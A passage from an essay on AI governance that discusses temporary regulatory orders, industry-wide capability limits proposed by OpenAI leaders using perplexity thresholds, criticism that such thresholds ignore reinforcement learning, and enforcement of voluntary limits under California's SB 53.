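A national regulator could have a matching power to issue a temporary order as soon as the international body acted. The order might last six or twelve months, long enough to consult companies and write a permanent rule. Officials might keep renewing temporary orders because the ordinary procedure is more work, but requiring a parliamentary vote on any renewal would discourage this.

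The emergency power would work better for tightening a rule briefly than for keeping it tight, because after thirty days the change needs the approval of both the United States and China. Either country could let the stricter limit lapse by doing nothing if it thought the limit hurt its own developers more than its rival's.

### Limits agreed among developers

Companies could change their own limits faster than any government could, because they don't need a treaty or statute. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. He suggested measuring models by perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. Each laboratory would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a set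 milestone.

A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed loosening the limits as safety methods improve. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), their post does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or the penalty for breaking the rules. Settling these questions takes governments the most time. OpenAI also reported that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", which suggests that one company would find it hard to keep to a limit that others ignored.

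Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw problems with perplexity. It reflects only the first stage of training, when a model learns from text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code or solve scientific problems. Developers facing a perplexity limit could therefore put more effort into reinforcement learning and produce a more capable model with the same score. A threshold based on computation has a similar weakness if it counts only the first stage. SB 53 avoids this problem by counting both stages.

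The companies do not present their agreement as a substitute for governments. Altman and Pachocki have also proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Developers could decide the technical measure, as classification societies do for parts of a ship, and governments could then require it by referring to it in their rules.

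California already has a way to enforce a voluntary limit without transposition. If a large developer wrote an agreed limit into the safety framework that SB 53 requires, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. But the developer could later drop the limit by revising its framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
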